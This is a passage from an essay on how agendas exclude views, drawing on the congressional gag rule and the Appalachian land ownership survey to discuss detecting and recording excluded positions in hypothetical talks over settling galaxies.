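The gag rule gave abolitionists a better argument. Most white northerners cared little about slaves, but they did care about their own right to petition. Jenkins and Stewart (2019), in *Causal inference and American political development*, conclude that the rule backfired once its opponents presented it as an attack on that right. *Meaning of the right of petition*, a dissertation on northern opinion, finds that the rule led to more petitions and angered the northern press. The American Anti-Slavery Society grew from more than 400 chapters in 1835 to over 2,000 in 1840, though it was already growing fast before the House adopted the rule.

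The 1840 version of the rule was easier to attack because it was harsher. Jenkins and Stewart estimate that refusing to receive the petitions at all reduced support for the rule by about 20 votes. Support among northern Democrats fell from 82 per cent in May 1836 to 35 per cent in December 1844, though few individual members had changed their minds. On the final vote, new northern Democrats favoured repeal by 51 to 21, while those who had served in the previous Congress favoured keeping the rule by 8 to 4. Many of the newcomers had faced opponents from the Liberty Party, founded in 1840 to oppose slavery. In 15 northern races, that party won more votes than the margin between the two main candidates.

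The gag rule's visibility helped bring it down, but its repeal was not inevitable. Support stayed close to half of the House for years, and Jenkins and Stewart think a small shift in its favor would probably have made the rule permanent. It also fell because it offended people who could vote. A public rule against the preservers would give them something to attack, but that might achieve little if no delegation cared about the rights it denied them. Repeal also restored only the right to be heard, and Congress did not abolish slavery in the District of Columbia until 1862.

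### The Senate's quieter method

The Senate received similar petitions and dealt with them less openly. John C. Calhoun of South Carolina wanted it to refuse them outright. He thought it was hypocritical to accept petitions and then bury them. The U.S. Senate's *Gag Rule* also paraphrases his view that once emancipation reached the floor of either chamber, "there would be no end to it". The Senate rejected his motion 36 to 10. Most senators wanted the subject to disappear, but feared that an open ban would turn a small, unpopular movement into champions of civil liberties.

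Instead, whenever a petition arrived, the Senate voted on whether to accept the question of receiving it. This was confusing enough to protect senators on every side. A voter in Ohio would have struggled to find out whether a senator had opposed the right to petition. Adams could quote the House's rule in one sentence, but few people could have explained what the Senate was doing, let alone organised a campaign against it.

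We can't attribute the whole difference between the chambers to openness, because voters elected the House directly while state legislatures chose senators, and the Senate had no one like Adams. But the senators' reasoning is good evidence that politicians who want to keep an issue off the agenda may prefer an obscure method because it gives opponents little to attack.

Opponents have even less to attack if there is no procedure at all. *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (Loury 1994) discusses the complaint, mainly from the American right, that people could safely express only the "correct" views on subjects such as abortion and affirmative action. Whether or not the complaint was fair, there was no written rule for critics to try to repeal, or for those who thought a view deserved its bad reputation to defend.

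### Is a public exclusion easier to justify?

These cases suggest a publicity test. An exclusion is easier to justify if those who impose it state it openly, give reasons, let people challenge it and can revise it. Part of the argument for this test comes from Rawls, who applies to politics the maxim that justice must be seen to be done. He says that even when we are sincere, we must consider what the people who lose by our reasoning can be expected to think of it.

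The gag rule does well on this test even though it was unjust. The House stated the rule and gave reasons, Adams challenged it at nearly every session, and the House eventually repealed it. So either publicity is not enough, or the test has to be stricter about who can challenge an exclusion. The people with most at stake were slaves, and the House had voted that they could not petition. If challenges must be open to the people whose claims a rule shuts out, the gag rule fails the test.

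Even the stricter test can allow bad exclusions. The negotiators could announce that they would not consider leaving galaxies untouched, publish their reasons, hear the preservers' objections and review the rule every five years, and their reasons might still be poor at every review. The preservers would nevertheless be better off than under the copied proposal form that nobody had thought about, because they would know that their option had been excluded and could show this to others.

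The test could also lead organisers to exclude value systems quietly, as the Senate did, if critics condemn open exclusions and overlook quiet ones. Publicity is therefore a useful standard only if somebody can also detect and record unannounced exclusions.

A more direct objection is that naming a barred view advertises it. The gag rule seems to have drawn attention to abolition. We now welcome that, but a rule that named a cult devoted to cruelty might draw attention to the cult too. Similarly, a public list of threats that negotiators refused to reward could suggest those threats to someone who hadn't thought of them. Forethought notes that people have published very little about threats between value systems, partly because learning about the subject can make threats more likely.

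The organisers could reduce this danger by describing conduct instead of naming groups. A rule that no party may gain from making others worse off gives a would-be extortionist very little information. But organisers can also hide a targeted exclusion in general language, as they did in the earlier example by requiring every proposal to include a plan for using resources. As a compromise, they could publish the general rule at once, let independent reviewers see each case in which they apply it, and release the details after a fixed period. Until then, the public would have to trust the reviewers. This seems acceptable when the organisers are withholding a method of extortion, but much less so when they are withholding a religious demand, because the only danger in publicising the demand is that people might agree with it.

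Rawls wants a constitution to fix basic liberties "once and for all", because people can't feel secure in a right that the next majority might remove. Someone worried about moral error, however, wants every exclusion to stay open to correction. Each view can be right about different questions. A permanent ban on enslaving people makes later corrections easier because it protects their ability to object to everything else, while a permanent ban on discussing untouched galaxies would give no one that protection.

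Whether it is legitimate to keep a value system off the agenda may depend partly on how much territory a rule covers. Goldstein and Salib imagine a civilisation spread across many star systems, with many levels of government and weaker requirements at the levels that cover more space. A planet could then settle questions that the widest body left open, and its mistakes would not bind other planets. This suits people who want to live by their own values at home, but not the preservers, whose demand covers most of the galaxies and so has to go to the widest body.

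A rule that every decision must stay revisable would deny a permanent guarantee to those who want most galaxies left untouched forever. It would also count against the settlers, because nobody can return a settled galaxy to its original state, whereas a later generation can lift a ban on settling it. A temporary ban therefore looks like the cautious choice. The settlers would answer that they permanently lose something with each year of delay, and how much that loss matters depends on the values the talks were supposed to discuss.

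## How could exclusion that leaves no vote be detected and put on record?

A rule that organisers must announce what they exclude does little good if they can exclude a view quietly or without noticing. Someone else then has to find and document the gap, as residents of Appalachia did around 1980 with the question of who owned their region's land.

### Fifty-five thousand parcels

In the spring of 1977, floods made worse by strip mining left thousands of people homeless in the Appalachian coalfields. Relief trailers stood empty because there was no land to put them on, and the government refused to seize any from the companies. Community groups formed a coalition, the Appalachian Alliance, and took the matter to the Appalachian Regional Commission, the government agency for the region's development. The Commission had never studied land ownership. Its officials told the groups that land problems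 were neither extensive nor severe, and the groups had no regional figures to challenge them. Gaventa and Bill Horton, who coordinated the research that followed, describe these events in Southern Exposure's *Digging Facts* (1982).

In 1978 the Commission was planning a study of where people lived, which would again have left out who owned the land. The Alliance objected and, to its members' surprise, the Commission gave them $130,000 to do the research themselves. Nearly 100 people took part, most of whom had never done formal research. They trained at the Highlander Center, a school for community organisers in Tennessee, and then went through the tax rolls in county courthouses.

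The Appalachian Land Ownership Task Force's *Who Owns Appalachia?* (1983) surveyed more than 55,000 parcels in 80 counties across six states, about 20 million acres of land and mineral rights. It found that people and companies from outside the county owned 72 per cent of the surveyed land and 79 per cent of the mineral rights. Three-quarters of the mineral owners paid less than 25 cents an acre in property tax. In Martin County, Kentucky, a railway's subsidiary owned coal valued at $7.6 million and paid $76 a year in tax on it, because the state taxed unmined coal at a tenth of a cent per $100. The subsidiary received more than $17 million in royalties from minerals in the county in 1981, according to Facing South's *Things Will Get Better and Better* (1982).

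These bills were public, but nobody had compiled them for the whole region. Some evidence was also missing because owners had never recorded millions of acres of mineral rights for tax. A Kentucky official later said the rate was so low "it simply wasn't worthwhile to report it". The near-exemption had therefore helped to hide how much the tax break was worth.

The Commission asked a panel of outside specialists to review the survey. The panel praised it but found faults. The researchers had not chosen the counties at random, had left out some companies' views, and had sometimes treated a correlation between ownership and poor services as proof that one caused the other. They had also counted a local person's land only if it came to at least 250 acres, while the minimum for an outsider or a company was 20 acres, so a 200-acre holding was left out if its owner was local.

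That rule inflates the 72 per cent. Dividing by all the land in the 80 counties avoids the problem and puts outsiders' share at 38 per cent, which is still a lot of land for an agency to have overlooked. This share is a minimum, because the survey skipped outsiders' smallest plots too.

### From a fact to a tax

When the Commission saw the findings, it released the main report but withheld the county case studies, saying they weren't objective. It also refused to announce the report to the press or print enough copies. But the Alliance had agreed beforehand that it could use the work as it wished after a certain date, and it sold hundreds of copies within weeks. In Alabama, legislators opposing a tax cut for the timber industry read the findings into the record during a filibuster. The cut passed, but only for plots under 2,500 acres, according to Southern Exposure's *Tax Revolt in Kentucky*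 (1982).

In August 1981, 26 people from 12 counties founded the Kentucky Fair Tax Coalition, now called Kentuckians For The Commonwealth. Southern Exposure's *Black Gold* (1990) describes its campaign. In 1982 the coalition lobbied for a bill to tax coal reserves, and legislative leaders kept the bill from reaching a floor vote. They did the same in 1986 and 1988. In Martin County, the tax board refused to consider raising the railway subsidiary's assessment. Four of the five school board members there worked for coal companies, and the board would not endorse a tax that would have funded its schools.

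Documenting the issue changed what opponents had to do, though it did not lead to a decision. Before the survey, officials could say there was no land problem. Afterwards, they had to block a particular bill, and people could find out who had blocked it. Fifty members of the coalition occupied the House speaker's office until he met them.

The coalition also went to court, and won in the Supreme Court of Kentucky in *Gillis v. Yount* (1988). The state constitution required uniform taxes on all property of the same class. In 1976 the legislature put unmined coal in a class of its own, and in 1978 it cut the tax rate for that class almost to nothing. The court used the legislative history to show that these were two steps in one plan to exempt coal. It found no hard information that the exemption helped "anyone but the coal owners", and struck down the separate class as arbitrary. When the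 state revalued the coal in Harlan County, its assessed value rose from $39,000 to $123 million.

The survey was only partly responsible for the campaigners' success, which also required lawyers, a court that the legislature did not control, and a tax clause already in the state constitution. Even a favorable ruling may not be enough. In 1971, well before the survey, Tennessee citizens won the right to have coal reserves taxed, but the state assigned one geologist to the work, who mapped three counties before moving to another job. Nine years after the ruling, the average tax was still 15 cents an acre.

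### A checklist for power

Gaventa later turned what he had learned into a framework called the power cube. Gaventa (2020) describes its three sides in *Beyond the Prepositions*. The first lists visible, hidden and invisible forms of power, which roughly match Lukes's three dimensions. The second lists the spaces where people might influence a decision. In closed spaces, officials decide in private. In invited spaces, they ask others to take part within set limits. Less powerful people create claimed spaces for themselves. The third side lists levels, from the household through the local and national to the global.

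The table turns the forms and spaces into questions about the allocation talks and the preservers, who want most galaxies left untouched.

| Space | Visible power | Hidden power | Invisible power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed: a private meeting of large delegations | Whose draft won? | Who chose the headings? | Does everyone present assume that stars are for using? |
| Invited: a hearing for outside groups | Whose requests did delegates adopt? | Who got an invitation, and to speak on what? | Do speakers ask only for what they think sounds reasonable? |
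| Claimed: the preservers' own assembly | Which demands won support? | Who could not afford to come? | Which beliefs does nobody there question? |

An investigator would ask these questions at each level, including in the national capitals where ministers may have turned the preservers away.

The cube is most useful as a warning about invited spaces. Porto Alegre in Brazil became famous for letting residents help set the city's budget. A conservative coalition that took power in 2004 kept the outward features of the process but returned to patronage. By then, community groups had put so much effort into the official meetings that they had lost the outside base they needed to object. A hearing at the talks could likewise become a formality and leave its participants with no outside base from which to object. In Zambia, one study found that international experts had shaped nutrition policy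 in technical language, while malnourished people had no clear voice.

People can use the cube to decide where to look, but it cannot show that power was at work in any of those places. Archon Fung, another theorist of power, doesn't accept hidden power as a separate form, because power of any kind may be hidden or open. His objection seems right as theory, but it matters little when the cube is used as a checklist. The studies Gaventa reviews show that campaigners and researchers can use the cube, but they don't compare it with other methods, so we can't say whether people find more with it.

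### Getting people to say what they want

Fear of the consequences can stop people from making proposals, but organisers can reduce it. A past chair of the Kentucky coalition told Facing South's *Schools and Taxes* (1986) that "People are afraid to speak out". The talks could accept anonymous proposals from anyone, with no penalty if they fail. This would help groups without a seat or a sponsor, and delegations that fear a proposal would harm their other bargains. In the earlier model of when a group makes a proposal, a group needs about a 21 per cent chance of a hearing if there is a penalty for failure, and 5 per cent if there is none.

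Anonymity does little to protect a group whose proposal reveals who wrote it. Suppose only three of 200 delegations come from countries with many preservers. Anyone who wants to punish the author has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly, and could punish all three. Anonymous proposals are also easy to fake in bulk. A trusted office could check who sent each one without publishing the names, but the system would then depend on that office. The office would also have to pass offers between the group and others, since nobody can trade with a group they can't reach.

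A survey would reach people who never send anything in. Organisers could ask a random sample, in private, what they want the future to contain, and compare the answers with what delegates propose. The questions would have to be open-ended, because a fixed list of answers would reproduce the agenda. The survey could still miss very small groups. If 2 per cent of people are preservers, a sample of 10,000 should include about 200 of them. But a view held by one person in 10,000, or about 800,000 people worldwide, has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in the sample.

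Some people will also hide an unpopular view from an interviewer. Survey researchers use list experiments to get around this. Half the sample sees four ordinary statements, and the other half sees the same four plus the sensitive one. People say only how many they agree with, so almost nobody reveals which ones. If the averages are 2.00 and 2.20, about 20 per cent agree with the sensitive statement. But even with 5,000 people in each half, the typical chance error is about two percentage points. That is as large as the preservers' whole share, so the method could not reliably detect them.

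If the survey found a view that was missing from the agenda, that would be a reason to investigate. It would not show that anyone had blocked the view, since people may hold it without caring whether the talks discuss it. The four-part test would still apply.

### Searching for what nobody sent in

The organisers could also appoint people, or use AI, to look for missing views in religious texts, court cases, petitions and material in minority languages. This would help most where the wording of the agenda has persuaded people that their demand doesn't belong on it. It mattered who did the searching in Appalachia, where some survey teams came from the affected communities and others mainly from colleges. Southern Exposure reports that action followed more often where the project had recruited people with land problems of their own.

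Two separate searches can give a rough estimate of how many views both missed. Ecologists count fish the same way. Suppose one team finds 40 views and another finds 30, with 20 on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's views, so its 30 are probably about half of all the views, which makes the total about 60. Together the teams found 50, so about ten are missing.

This works only if the teams search independently. If both rely on the same AI model, their lists might share 28 views. They would have found only 42 views between them, but the same arithmetic would put the total at about 43, so they would think they had almost finished. Since different models often give similar answers, using two models may not solve the problem. It would be safer to have people do one search and AI the other, or to let settlers and preservers each run their own.

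### Keeping the evidence

Organisers can publish a list of the views they considered and did not take up, with reasons. Anthropic's exercise with the public did part of this by releasing the losing statements along with the votes. Such a list would make it harder to use a narrow heading or a short deadline to drop a view without explanation. Reasons help because people can test them, as the Kentucky court did with the coal exemption. But organisers can give the same stock reason, such as "outside the scope", for hundreds of views, and the list can't include views that never reached them. Under the publicity test, organisers could still withhold the details of a threat.

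The Kentucky case is also a good reason to keep early drafts. Neither the 1976 law nor the 1978 law contained a stated plan to exempt coal, and the court needed their history to show that there was one. At the talks, drafts would show when a clause disappeared or when a new rule first appeared.

Records of the talks also need protection, so copies should be kept in several places, including some outside the organisers' control. Facing South's *This Has Gone Far Enough* (1982) describes residents' accounts of mysterious courthouse fires and forged deeds across the survey area. The Alliance's right to publish independently helped the survey more than the Commission's goodwill did.

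Delegates who know that an archive will keep their drafts may stop writing things down. Delaying publication would reassure them, but the delay might be too long. The US Constitutional Convention of 1787 met in secret, and James Madison's notes on its debates did not appear until 1840. If records were published that long after lock-in, people would learn what they had lost only when they could no longer do anything about it.

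Setting a date to reopen the settlement would help groups that missed the first round. This works best if the question comes up automatically, because then nobody has to risk proposing it. New York's constitution requires a vote every 20 years on whether to hold a constitutional convention. Voters said no in 1977, 1997 and 2017, and each refusal is on record. By contrast, the seabed authority's review stalled because members had to agree to start it.

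Reopening also gives the other side another chance. In 2016 Kentucky legislators proposed exempting much of the state's unmined coal from property tax again (Louisville Public Media, 2016). The state must still value and assess that coal, according to the Kentucky Department of Revenue's *Unmined Coal Property Tax Return*. Settling a galaxy, unlike cutting a tax, is irreversible, so a reopening date would do little for the preservers unless the agreement also forbade irreversible steps before that date.

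The surveys and searches would have to start before anyone called the talks, because they take time. The Appalachian survey took 21 months from its first training session to its final report, while the convention that MacAskill imagines would last one month. AI could greatly shorten the searching and sorting, but people would still need time to hear that they could submit a view and to decide whether to trust the promise of anonymity.

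### What a search would still miss

No list of views can be complete, because people can always split a view more finely or invent another. Most possible views have no supporters, so Polsby's rule of looking for views that identifiable people hold gives a sensible place to stop. The organisers could then say how far they had looked, for instance that they had tried to include any view held by at least one person in 10,000. Others could check that claim, unlike a claim to have considered everything.

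People who look for excluded issues can also leave some out themselves. Looking back on the survey, one participant described being "brainwashed" into seeing everything in terms of land ownership. Another complained that by settling on taxes, the group was "treating the symptoms". The survey had shown that outsiders owned much of the region, but the campaigns that followed focused mostly on how much tax they should pay and largely dropped the question of whether they should own it at all. Nobody seems to have suppressed that question. It was lost the way many issues are, because the group had urgent local battles to fight and never found time to discuss it seriously.

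Surveys and searches also record what people want now, after any influence has already shaped those wants. Longer conversations might bring out more, but they might also change people's minds. One participant said the study "kind of turned the lights on" for local people by showing them that several problems were really one. They may have recognised something they half knew, or they may have picked up the researchers' theory. Knowing what they had said to each other before the researchers came would help us tell which.

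Animals, people not yet born and some digital minds can't answer a survey or send in a proposal, so they leave no complaint for investigators to find. Investigators could look for effects on them instead. The Appalachian researchers collected more than 100 measures of life in each county, such as income and housing, which let them look for harm where nobody had complained. The record of the talks could similarly list every kind of being that a draft would affect and who, if anyone, had spoken for each.

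A blank on that list would at least be visible, but a name on it might not mean that the group was well represented. Advocates for wild animals could ask for opposite things, and the animals can't tell us which advocate is right. One might ask for planets full of forests. Another might believe that most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy, and ask that nobody take them to other planets.
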